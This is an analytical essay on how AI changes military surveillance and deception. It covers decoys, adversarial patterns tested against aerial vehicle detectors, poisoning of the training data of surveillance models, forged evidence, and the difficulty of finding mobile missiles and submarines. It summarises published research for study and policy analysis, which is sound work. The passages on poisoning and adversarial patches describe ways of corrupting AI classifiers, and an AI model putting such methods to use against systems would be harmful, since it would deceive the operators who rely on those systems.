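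A service could keep one team that works from the raw evidence and sees the AI's assessment only after writing its own. Its members would need to practise analysing evidence without AI regularly, and Warren and colleagues suggest building special datasets to help train analysts. The team would cost money every year and often reach the same answer as the AI more slowly, so its budget would be easy to cut.

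## Deception and concealment aimed at AI analysis

The fourth premise is that an opponent cannot restore concealment. Armies have long practised denial, which hides true information, and deception, which supplies false information. They can now try to mislead an AI program as well as an analyst, and can use AI to plan the deception. An attacker would still find it very hard to hide an invasion force of 100,000, but easier to mislead observers about its size, location or purpose.

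### Five ways to mislead an analysis

Hiding prevents sensors from collecting data, which leaves AI software nothing to examine. A launcher can stay in a tunnel or move only between satellite passes, although more satellites make such movement harder by shortening the gaps. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the satellites, drones and radio direction-finders now used to watch ground troops, and concludes that hiding better is no longer enough and that troops must also manage what the enemy sees.

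Decoys defeat classification, the step at which software or an analyst decides what an object is. The sensor records the dummy accurately, but the software or analyst mistakes it for the real thing. *To Survive, Deceive* (Hémez, 2021) describes a well-known photograph from the preparations for D-Day in which four men carry what looks like a 30-ton Sherman tank. A misleading pattern on a real tank also targets classification, by making the software overlook the tank.

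False signals cause harm mainly in sensor fusion. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* calls them technical deception, as opposed to physical deception with dummies and false positions. The Strategy Bridge gives the example of "phantom ships", which appear on tracking maps in places they never sailed. These maps rely on positions that ships broadcast, so a false broadcast adds a ship to the map. A photograph of the spot would show empty sea, but a program that accepts the broadcast without checking it may include the phantom ship in every later estimate.

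An opponent who alters the images or labels used to train a model can make it misread a kind of terrain or vehicle months later, as the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* explains. No government has disclosed such an attack on its own surveillance models, but China's army is preparing for this sort of contest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that it trains troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed poisoned data to an opponent's systems and to overwhelm them with noise. It also drills its units to notice when their own machines are wrong.

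Fabricated open-source evidence, such as a forged order or a fake video of a troop train, affects interpretation. It can also reach the public and foreign governments, whom a defender may need to convince that an attack is coming.

### Geist's fog-of-war machines

Edward Geist, a policy researcher at RAND, expects AI to favor the side that hides over the side that searches. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) introduced the term "fog-of-war machine" for an AI system that plans and runs deception to confuse an opponent's sensors and analysts. Geist developed the idea in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*.

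Geist and Blumenthal argue that the deceiver has better data than its opponent. An army has complete records of its own vehicles, radio habits and movements, so it can model how it looks from outside and test a disguise before using it. Its opponent has to learn the same things from patchy observations, some of which the army has planted. Geist and Blumenthal also think deception has underperformed because armies planned it haphazardly. Even the British planners who persuaded Germany in the Second World War to expect the invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy worked, according to one study, "much in the manner of college students perpetrating a hoax". Software could plan deception systematically and continuously.

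Geist and Blumenthal based their forecast on generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other's results. They expected the method to work for radar and radio signatures as well as faces. It can also make things that resemble nothing in particular, such as a picture they reproduce that looks like a cluttered room at first glance but contains no identifiable object. An army that arranged its dummies, radio traffic and real vehicles to be similarly ambiguous would confuse observers without making them believe anything false. Software that detects fakes would not help much, because it needs genuine examples for comparison, and a careful army would mix false traffic into its real signals to deny observers a clean sample. Geist calls the result "engineered multistability", which Insight Turkey's review of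 his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* explains as a situation with several reasonable interpretations, none of which an observer can quickly confirm or rule out.

Identical vehicles are also hard to track for mathematical reasons. If a satellite photographs ten identical lorries in one place and ten in another an hour later, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match the first ten with the second. A third photograph raises the number of possible histories to (10!)², about 13 trillion. Standard methods quickly find the best match between two photographs. With three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Adding sensors provides more clues but also more combinations to check.

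*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) sets out two limits to the book's point. First, complexity results describe the worst case, and most battlefields may be much easier. Lorries keep to roads and have a top speed, which rules out nearly all of the 13 trillion histories. Second, a commander can manage with a nearly optimal answer, which often takes far less computing. Both replies rest on assumptions about the enemy's behaviour, which the enemy can try to violate. But planning a deception is also a hard computing problem, so the fog-of-war machine would have to settle for approximate answers too.

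Geist's point about unreliable data is stronger. Lin explains that an analyst needs a theory of which reports are untrustworthy in order to decide which to disregard, and that this theory has to come from outside the reports. If the theory is wrong, more data can make the estimate worse. Israeli intelligence used the Concept as this kind of theory in 1973, and Egypt's deception worked because it fitted the Concept.

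*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic contests that AI could change. Burdette and colleagues imagine a system that directs swarms of decoys, times troop movements to gaps in satellite coverage, generates radio traffic and sometimes reveals real units on purpose. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, such a system could hide a tank without making it invisible, by surrounding it with so many ambiguous objects that the searcher cannot sort them in time. Burdette and colleagues advise the American military to use AI to exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". They call their assessment preliminary. Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so it extends his theory and does not independently confirm it.

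### A hundred launchers and nine hundred decoys

Suppose an army has 100 real missile launchers and 900 decoys. An opponent's classifier flags 90% of the real launchers and 10% of the decoys, or 90 of each, so half of the flagged objects are real. If the army improves its decoys until the classifier flags half of them, the classifier still flags 90 real launchers but also flags 450 decoys, so only one flagged object in six is real. An attacker who wanted to hit every flagged object would need 540 weapons instead of 180.

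The opponent's obvious response is to add sensors. The table shows the effect of accepting an object only when every sensor accepts it, assuming the sensors have the same error rates and their errors are independent.

| Sensors that must agree | Real launchers flagged | Poor decoys flagged | Share of flags that are real | Good decoys flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
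| One | 90 | 90 | 50% | 450 | 17% |
| Two | 81 | 9 | 90% | 225 | 26% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% | 113 | 39% |

Extra sensors eliminate almost all poor decoys, but good decoys remain in the majority even with three sensors, and the strict rule misses 27 real launchers. The good decoys in the table are unusually good, because each has an even chance of fooling every kind of sensor. An inflatable launcher may look right to a camera but stay cold in infrared and return a weak radar echo. A decoy with a heater, metal panels and a motor fools more sensors but costs more to build and move. A real launcher can weigh tens of tonnes, so it also leaves ruts in soft ground that an inflatable is too light to make.

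A decoy is also more likely to be detected the longer it is watched. If it has a 50% chance of passing each inspection, and the inspections are independent, it has only about a 3% chance of passing five. Repeated photographs of a motionless dummy are not independent, but its stillness eventually becomes suspicious. AI could help by tracking all 1,000 objects for weeks and checking whether fuel lorries visit each one, whether its crew ever appears and whether its radio moves when it does. A human team could do this for only a few. Geist's planner would respond by sending fuel lorries to the decoys, but the deception would then require real lorries, drivers and fuel.

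Long observation favours the state trying to detect deception. A state hiding its weapons stockpile has to sustain the deception for years, whereas a state planning a surprise attack needs it to last only until the attack begins, perhaps a few days.

A spy in the decoy factory could be more useful than another satellite, because he might know which serial numbers are dummies. A plan with 900 decoys requires many people who could talk. But human sources can also deceive. During the Second World War, Britain controlled the German spies on its territory, and their reports helped convince Germany that the main Allied landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais.

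### Tests on image classifiers

Researchers have tried to make software overlook real vehicles by covering part of them with specially computed patterns. They test a pattern digitally by adding it to an existing image, or physically by printing it, attaching it to a vehicle and photographing the vehicle from above. The patterns have worked far better in digital tests than in physical ones.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial patterns both digitally and in the field for the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. Their digital patterns cut detection to nearly zero for three models. They then drove a Jeep with printed patterns through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The patterns disrupted the software's detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where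 the camera could no longer resolve their detail. The researchers estimate that a pattern would have to be at least as big as a football field to work against distant sensors.

By one calculation, a pattern that fooled the software in 99% of video frames would still expose the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that the pattern's failures are spread evenly, but a pattern that works from one angle may work for many frames in a row.

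Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success with three cars, which they filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. In digital tests, strips around the car cut the detector's confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for a pattern on the roof. When printed, the roof pattern worked better. From 40 metres it reduced average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the strips left it at 43% in one trial and 75% in another. Results from 60 metres varied more, and in one trial the roof pattern also left confidence at 75%. The conditions favoured the attackers, who had full knowledge of the detector, an old model called YOLOv3. Even a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29% in the digital tests, so part of the effect comes from covering the car.

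The newest physical test is inconclusive. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, restricted their patterns to colours that a particular printer could reproduce. They detected no effect from the printed versions, but their data are consistent with a success rate of up to 13.3%, a range that includes the 12.1% their simulation had predicted. They also cite an earlier experiment by Du and colleagues in which printed patterns on and beside cars worked against an overhead detector.

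All these tests used images taken from aircraft or high buildings. Woo and Lee's roof pattern covers about one square metre, so it would fill only four pixels in a satellite image with half-metre resolution. That is too few to show any pattern. Printed patterns may therefore help hide a vehicle from a low-flying drone, but they are unlikely to hide an army from satellites.

Radar images are vulnerable too. Zhang and colleagues digitally added the bright echoes of small reflectors to radar images of vehicles, and a model's accuracy score fell from 57% to 32%. When they retrained the model on such images, the score recovered to 56%. They think that once an army understands a trick, updating the software is often trivial and can be done in hours. Noticing the trick may take much longer, because it depends on spot checks and luck.

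Crude methods can also work. In 2023 Russia laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US military command for the Middle East, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it hard for many image models to recognise an aircraft. The tyres would rarely fool a person, and they probably wouldn't fool a model trained on enough images of tyre-covered bombers.

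### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999 to drive them out of Kosovo, and its pilots often flew above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences. Yugoslav troops put out dummy tanks, built fake guns from logs and old truck wheels, and stretched plastic sheeting across a river to look like a bridge. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported that investigators for an unpublished US Air Force survey had found 14 destroyed tanks, compared with the roughly 120 the Pentagon had announced. NATO defended a figure of 93 from its own review.

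Decoys explain only part of that difference. Some pilots hit the same tank twice, Yugoslav crews hid real tanks in woods and barns, and NATO said the crews had towed wrecks away before investigators arrived. Even so, the best-equipped air forces in the world could not establish how much they had destroyed before people searched the ground, and the count was still disputed afterward.

Ukraine used simple decoys from the first year of Russia's invasion, and War on the Rocks reports that they confused Russian forces. Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, each worth far more than a decoy.

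Russia has since made decoys a routine part of its air attacks. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes foam and wooden drones fitted with a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. According to media reports, they make up half of the drones in Russian attacks. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He writes that he is proposing that decoys affect automated classifiers and has not observed it. The successes in Kosovo and Ukraine came mainly against pilots, radar crews and missile stocks.

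His own best example used a false radio call rather than a dummy. In January 2025 his unit did not know whether it still held a trench near Pokrovsk, so he radioed for help, pretending to be inside. Russian troops were listening and gave away their position. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two of their soldiers coming out of a bunker to search the trench, apparently with a prisoner. A state could use the same idea to learn what its rival can intercept or recognise, by showing it something false and watching for a reaction. A defender who mobilises at every sign of danger would give a future attacker much of this information.

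### What each side must spend

Maurin judges a decoy by two tests: whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver did, and whether it gives the deceiver more freedom to act. Russia's decoy drones pass the first test against expensive defences. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. Shooting down 100 decoys with $500,000 missiles would cost $50 million, against at most $1 million for the decoys. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500. If one Sting stops each decoy, the defence costs $250,000, which may be less than the decoys cost.

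A similar calculation applies to intelligence. If a decoy costs *D*, passes the first classifier with probability *p*, and each flag then needs a closer look that costs *c*, the decoy has paid for itself after

*n* = *D* / (*pc*)

rounds of searching. With invented figures of $100,000 for a dummy launcher, $5,000 for a closer look and an even chance of passing, it takes 40 rounds. If the searcher improves the classifier so that only 10% pass, it takes 200. If the "closer look" is a $2 million missile, a decoy that passes half the time pays for itself ten times over in the first round.

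A single software update works for the finder against all 900 decoys, while the hider may have to rebuild every one. The hider's advantage is surprise. Maurin notes that a false signature may work the first time it is used and fail once the enemy has trained a system on confirmed examples. An army can therefore save its best deception for the day of an attack. The finder then has to pay every year for varied sensors, spot checks and its own trial decoys, without knowing which trick it is guarding against.

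Maurin's second test matters more for strategic surprise. An attacker who hopes to win a war in its first days would accept a bad exchange rate on decoys if they kept the enemy confused for two extra days. The attacker may not need many decoys either, since Ukraine's attack on Kursk and Israel's on Iran relied more on giving the enemy an innocent explanation for what it could see, which costs almost nothing.

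### Forged documents and false images

AI makes false evidence easier to produce and more convincing. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency examined documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, a claim the US government had cited in its case for war. Inspectors found within hours that the documents were forged. One letter bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. A language model could find that mistake in seconds, but it could as easily help a forger avoid it.

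Deception is harder when analysts can check images against older records. After a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia published satellite images that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers away from their base that day. The investigative group Bellingcat compared them with commercial images of the same places and found that vegetation and other details matched a date several weeks earlier. Daily satellite coverage has made such comparisons much easier. A forger who fakes an image of an armoured column now has to make it consistent with other companies' images of the same road, including those taken before anyone knew the road would matter.

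This protection is weaker for things that no satellite records, such as a cabinet discussion or an officer's phone call. Volume is also a problem. War on the Rocks warns that AI platforms fed on public data may base their recommendations on synthetic events. If one program writes fifty posts about troops at a station, software that counts them as fifty witnesses will assign high confidence to a false conclusion. The software should count the posts as one source, which requires detecting that they share an author.

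In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that the spread of AI analysis gives militaries a reason to corrupt the data their adversaries use. The United States, Russia, China and Israel all use AI to support decisions, and Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find American bases. A state without good satellites of its own depends most on public data and has fewer ways to check it.

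AI-generated forgeries also make true evidence harder to believe. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, intelligence agencies may have to declassify sensitive material to be believed, and even this may not be enough. In 2022, American and British warnings about Ukraine failed to convince several allies, who had only ordinary doubts about intelligence. A government that published an intercepted invasion order today would also have to persuade such allies that the order was not AI-generated.

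### When reassurance is hard to believe

Geist and Blumenthal describe a future in which countries can no longer judge the military balance between them. Honest attempts to build trust would struggle, because each side would have to consider that the other might be showing it a high-tech Potemkin village, or false front.

Suppose a government puts the chance of attack at 40%, and its rival then releases images of troops going home. If such images are ten times as likely to come from a state that has given up the attack as from one that still plans it, Bayes' theorem lowers the estimate to about 6%. If convincing fakes make them only twice as likely, the estimate falls to 25%. The rival may have sent every soldier home in both cases. In the earlier mobilisation example, 25% was far above the level that justified moving a brigade, and the rival might take that move as a reason to bring its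 troops back.

Reassurance can fail without any AI. In mid-February 2022 Russia announced that units were leaving the Ukrainian border and released film of tanks on trains, but American officials replied that it had added as many as 7,000 troops. Allied governments could settle the matter with their own satellites, and collecting evidence independently remains the best answer to fabricated reassurance. A state that really wants to calm a neighbour can let the neighbour's inspectors choose which barracks to visit. Doing so reveals something true about its forces, so a state that relies on decoys for safety may refuse.

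Successful deception can also lead an enemy to strike the wrong place. Corn's *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* considers an army that makes its enemy believe a unit is at a location where there are in fact civilians. Corn finds the law unsettled on who is responsible if the enemy strikes them, though it is hard to treat merely misleading an opponent as an attack in its own right. In a crisis, the political damage might matter more than the legal uncertainty, since the deceived side would have killed people it did not mean to attack and would look like the aggressor.

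Experts at RAND workshops in 2017 worried that commanders might order nuclear strikes on the advice of AI assistants that someone had fed false information, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). In August 2026, the admiral who leads US special operations said that AI-enabled deception raises the chance of a large conflict (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). A third country, or a group with a grievance, could also plant false evidence of an attack that neither rival had planned.

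Geist is less gloomy than his term suggests, and his book's conclusion is titled "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism", according to Schweitzer Online's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. Confusion makes a promise of peace hard to believe, but it also makes an attacker doubt that he has found every weapon he needs to destroy.

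## Whether mobile missiles and submarines can stay hidden

A state can protect its nuclear weapons from a first strike by hardening them or by hiding them. A hardened missile sits in an underground silo that only a very close explosion can destroy. More accurate warheads have weakened that protection. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a tenfold gain in accuracy lets an attacker destroy a silo with a thousandth of the explosive power. Accuracy does not help against a hidden missile, because the attacker does not know where to aim. Russia, China and North Korea therefore carry some missiles on large lorries, called mobile launchers. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France also send missiles to sea in submarines.

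AI cannot yet find mobile missiles and submarines as easily as it can find an army. If it could, few states could count on being able to retaliate. A large country that has dispersed its launchers and sent its submarines to sea can still hide enough of them to retaliate. Launchers in their peacetime garrisons are much easier to destroy, and so are small arsenals in small countries.

### What a disarming strike needs

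To disarm an opponent, an attacker has to complete five steps against each weapon:

1. Find it, or at least the area it is in.
2. Identify it, so as not to waste warheads on ordinary lorries or decoys.
3. Track it until the attack arrives.
4. Reach it before it fires or moves away.
5. Destroy it.

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) uses the business term "value chain" for such a sequence. The attacker also has to complete it against nearly every weapon at once, since any that survive the first explosions could be launched in retaliation within minutes. American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 2026, but those strikes were spread over 38 days.

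Suppose each of the five steps works 99% of the time, independently of the others. All five then work against a given launcher about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). If an attacker destroys each of *n* launchers independently with probability *p*, the average number of survivors is *n*(1 − *p*) and the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
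|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still leave five intact on average and would have almost no chance of destroying them all. A 90% chance of destroying all 100 would require about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one.

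These figures are calculated as if each launcher's survival were independent of the others'. That is unlikely, because one mistake could save many launchers at once. Suppose the attacker's system has a 90% chance of destroying every launcher and a 10% chance of a shared fault that lets half of them escape. The average is still five survivors, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 90%, and 50 launchers survive when the attack fails. More warheads would not help if the fault made the software send them all to the wrong lorries.

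The attacker might not discover the fault in advance. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states may not practise with all their countermeasures in peacetime, so software that tracks launchers well during exercises could fail in a war. They describe an experimental US Air Force missile-recognition program that worked well under ideal conditions. When testers gave it images from a steeper angle, with several missiles instead of one, it was right 25% of the time while reporting a 90% success rate. Engineers can correct such errors during a long conventional war, but a disarming strike would be over before they could make the first correction. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American Patriot system needed eleven software changes before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight.

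### The case that hiding is getting harder

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles during the Cold War much better than most scholars had assumed. The United States laid lines of underwater microphones across the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines had to cross to bring their short-range missiles within range of America. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed it down. The Soviet navy later received longer-range missiles and kept its submarines near home, but the Americans followed them there, with help from taps on Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (June 2026) quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled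 that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

The commander never had to test his confidence in a war, and the advantage did not last because newer submarines are much quieter. In 2018 a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer told Congress that the navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines when a crisis began. The Cold War record shows that a determined state can find submarines their owners think are hidden, but that the owners can make them hard to find again.

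*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, makes the best-known case that technology now favours the attacker. They argue that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and that a "revolution in remote sensing" has undercut concealment. Lieber told Inside Science that nuclear forces were becoming "more and more vulnerable to pre-emptive attacks". In one of their models, radar satellites could see most of North Korea's road network despite the mountains. This establishes that mountains alone would not hide North Korea's launchers, but an attacker who can see the road must still pick out the launcher among other vehicles and hit it before it moves.

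In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani consider three ways AI might weaken nuclear deterrence. AI could help a state find and destroy an opponent's weapons, disrupt the opponent's command system, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They doubt that AI will soon make any leader confident enough to attack, but they think fear of such an attack could itself be dangerous.

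Pimpale argues that most of the technologies needed for a disarming strike already exist but cost too much to deploy at scale, and that AI could cut that cost by automating much of their design and engineering. In Pimpale's scenario, one country has a large lead in AI in the mid-2030s. Pimpale thinks that in two to four years this country could build a surveillance system capable of finding most missile submarines, and in three to five years a missile defence capable of stopping a weakened retaliation.

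Missile defence lets an attacker miss a few weapons in a first strike. The United States now has 44 interceptors to defend its territory, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of hitting a warhead. If five missiles with one warhead each survived a first strike, the United States could fire eight interceptors at every warhead, and the chance that any got through would be under 1%. If each missile carried three warheads, there would be only about three interceptors per warhead, and on average one or two of the fifteen warheads would arrive. Both figures assume that the missiles carry no decoys and that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool them all.

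Pimpale would add about 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. That is $200,000 each, less than the $250,000 that Fetter and Sankaran give for building one of SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites, even though an interceptor would also need a rocket motor and a seeker to steer it into a rising missile. Pimpale considers mass production the biggest uncertainty, because much of the knowledge it requires is in the heads of experienced workers. The forecast for software may be too cautious, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. But even if AI could design an interceptor in a week, a factory would still need time to make 100,000 of them.

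### Finding launchers on land

A mobile launcher is about the size of an articulated lorry and travels on roads, so a good satellite camera can photograph it. But the camera needs daylight and mostly clear skies, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that places on land have both for about 30% of the hours in a year. They checked the 2021 weather at four American bases for nuclear submarines and bombers, and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time. An attacker could wait for a clear day over one garrison, but would rarely get one over every garrison at once in a country as large as Russia or China.

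Synthetic aperture radar can produce detailed images by day or night and through cloud, by combining echoes collected along a satellite's path. Moving-target indication detects moving vehicles by the small change in frequency that their motion causes in the echo. Canada's first radar imaging satellite, launched in 1995, weighed 2,750 kilograms, cost about $840 million in 2022 prices and had a resolution of eight metres. The Finnish company Iceye now builds 85-kilogram satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres for $5 million to $10 million each. According to SpaceNews, Iceye claims that its images can be used to identify specific types of military equipment.

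The saving is smaller than these prices suggest. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking launchers, which would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched for fast-moving vehicles in a given area only 40% to 67% of the time. Each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a small radar satellite today can survey about a hundredth as much ground as one of those large ones. A hundred small satellites would therefore cover as much ground as one large one and cost $500 million to $1 billion, so searching a whole country has not become dramatically cheaper. But a hundred satellites pass overhead far more often than one, which makes them much better at watching a few known garrisons.

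Governments are expanding their radar satellite coverage. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a new moving-target radar system in 2028, according to Pimpale, who thinks China will have a similar system at about the same time. Germany signed a €1.7 billion deal with Iceye and the arms maker Rheinmetall in December 2025 for its own radar satellite network, and Poland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Finland have made similar deals, according to The Space Review. China has also tracked a moving oil tanker with a radar satellite that stays over the same part of the Earth, 35,800 kilometres up. Chen reports in the South China Morning Post that three such satellites could keep watch over high-value targets worldwide. But the tanker was about 340 metres long, much longer than a missile launcher, which is about 20 metres.

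AI would have to sort the results, and it would face the base-rate problem described earlier. In Fetter and Sankaran's example, software that mistakes 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. An attacker who could search only the roads near the garrisons would get far fewer false targets.

### Keeping track and striking in time

Radar satellites currently pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could drive 20 kilometres. In open terrain, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres (π × 20²). If it has to stay on a single road, the search narrows to a 40-kilometre stretch.

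A crew that knows the satellites' orbits can also hide the launcher during each pass and move it between passes. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies exaggerated the danger to Russian and Chinese launchers by assuming that crews would not take even simple steps like these. Using a model that combines several kinds of sensor, including radar satellites, he finds that crews can keep mobile missiles safe today by changing how they operate, and that technical countermeasures could protect the missiles into the near future.

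More satellites would make hiding harder. With 30 minutes between passes, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour needs a shelter every 20 kilometres, or 30 shelters along 600 kilometres of road. With five minutes between passes, it needs one about every three kilometres, or 180 in all. Once satellite coverage is continuous, the attacker can see which shelter the launcher enters. The defender could then roof over the road. Metal mesh blocks radar and cloth blocks cameras, and Pimpale thinks a state could cover a few hundred miles of remote government road within months. The attacker might respond with satellites that detect exhaust fumes, and the defender with sealed tunnels or electric launchers.

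Pimpale argues that this contest would eventually turn cheap mobile missiles into an expensive fixed system, like the shelter networks that the United States planned for its MX missile and then abandoned. The Carter administration's version would have hidden 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. Such a system does, however, force the attacker to hit every shelter or section of tunnel that might contain a missile.

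Disguising missiles is cheaper than building decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile small enough to fit in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran write that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished the vehicle from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. A few missiles disguised this way could be harder to find than a few hundred decoys.

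Even perfect tracking leaves the attacker with a delay. Horowitz points out that after sensors locate a launcher, the attacker must send its position to a weapon, and the launcher will have moved by the time the weapon arrives. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles could take hours to reach targets inside Russia or China. A hypersonic glider, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere, arrives only 3 to 6 minutes sooner than a ballistic missile on its usual path.

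The attacker could try to destroy the whole area the launcher could have reached. Suppose one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres and arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. Seven warheads could cover the 40 kilometres of road where the launcher might be, but covering the circle it could reach in open country would take at least 45. Fetter and Sankaran estimate similar numbers, with up to a dozen warheads for a single road and at least several dozen if the launcher has several roads or can leave them. In this example, destroying 100 launchers would take 700 warheads if each launcher kept to a single road, or at least 4,500 if they were in open country. New START, the arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

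The area to be covered grows with the square of the delay, so a faster strike would need far fewer warheads. If the missile arrived ten minutes after the last sighting, the open circle would shrink to 140 square kilometres and eight warheads could cover it. Pimpale notes that a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, flying lower than usual, could reach inland targets in less than ten minutes. The attacker would have to get enough submarines into position without alarming the defender, but if it did, continuous tracking would be much more dangerous than it appears from Fetter and Sankaran's longer flight times.

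Another solution would be to send new directions to missiles in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles for this, because an opponent might jam the signal or divert a warhead. American warheads also cannot manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. An attacker would therefore need a new kind of missile as well as new satellites.

### Garrisons and the need for surprise

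These difficulties arise only after the launchers leave their garrisons. According to Pimpale, Russia and China normally keep theirs at base in peacetime, although Russia sends some regiments on patrol. Suppose 100 launchers are parked at ten bases, and the attacker aims two warheads at each base. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying the base, independently of the other, the pair has a 99% chance. The 20 warheads then have a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of destroying all ten bases. Destroying the same launchers after they had dispersed might require hundreds or thousands of warheads.

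In peacetime, many submarines are also in port, where satellites can see them. Pimpale therefore thinks an attack without warning would be the most feasible kind, since the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the defender could launch.

Such an attack would have to be a strategic surprise. Pimpale expects it to take months of preparation by several military services, and any leak could lead the defender to disperse its forces. The satellites and software that help an attacker find garrisons could therefore also help the defender notice the preparations. A few hours' warning would be enough for many launchers to leave their bases. Dispersal takes fairly few resources, unlike a national mobilisation, so a defender could order it on a much less certain warning.

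### Searching the open ocean

Submarines are much harder to find than mobile missiles on land because light and radio waves travel poorly through seawater. Sound travels well, so navies mainly listen for the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller, a method called passive sonar. But modern nuclear submarines are very quiet. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as an example of how hard it is for one submarine to detect another.

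American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia, according to Fetter and Sankaran. They imagine a new magnetic sensor that reliably detects a submarine five kilometres away, while ordinary magnetic sensors reach only a few hundred metres. Each new sensor would cover about 79 square kilometres, so an attacker would need almost 4 million of them to cover the patrol area continuously. The attacker could instead mount the sensors on drones and sweep the area once a day. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour would search a strip 10 kilometres wide, or 28,800 square kilometres a day, so the sweep would require about 10,000 drones in the air at all times. It would require about 100,000 underwater vehicles travelling at a tenth of that speed.

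Even if AI doubled the sensor's range, the attacker would still need 5,000 drones or 50,000 underwater vehicles. A daily sweep would also not be enough to track a submarine, which covers about 220 kilometres between sweeps at a quiet five knots.

Sweeping the whole area once does not guarantee finding the submarine, because it can move into water that the searchers have already checked. Search theory, which mathematicians developed for the US Navy in the Second World War, gives the probability of detection in a random search as

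*P* = 1 − e^(−*S*/*A*),

where *S* is the total area swept and *A* is the area in which the submarine might be. Sweeping an area equal to the whole ocean patrol zone finds a given submarine 63% of the time. Sweeping three times as much raises the figure to 95%, but it never reaches 100%. As Stefanick explains, this is true even if the sensor never misses a submarine within range and the submarine does not know that anyone is looking for it.

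Real sensors also raise false alarms. Suppose 1,000 sensors each test for a submarine once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. They would produce 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 86 a day, and someone would have to send an aircraft or a ship to check each one. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but the sensors then miss more submarines. AI can improve this trade-off by learning to recognise whales, waves and fishing boats, but it cannot recover a sound that has become too faint to separate from the noise of the ocean.

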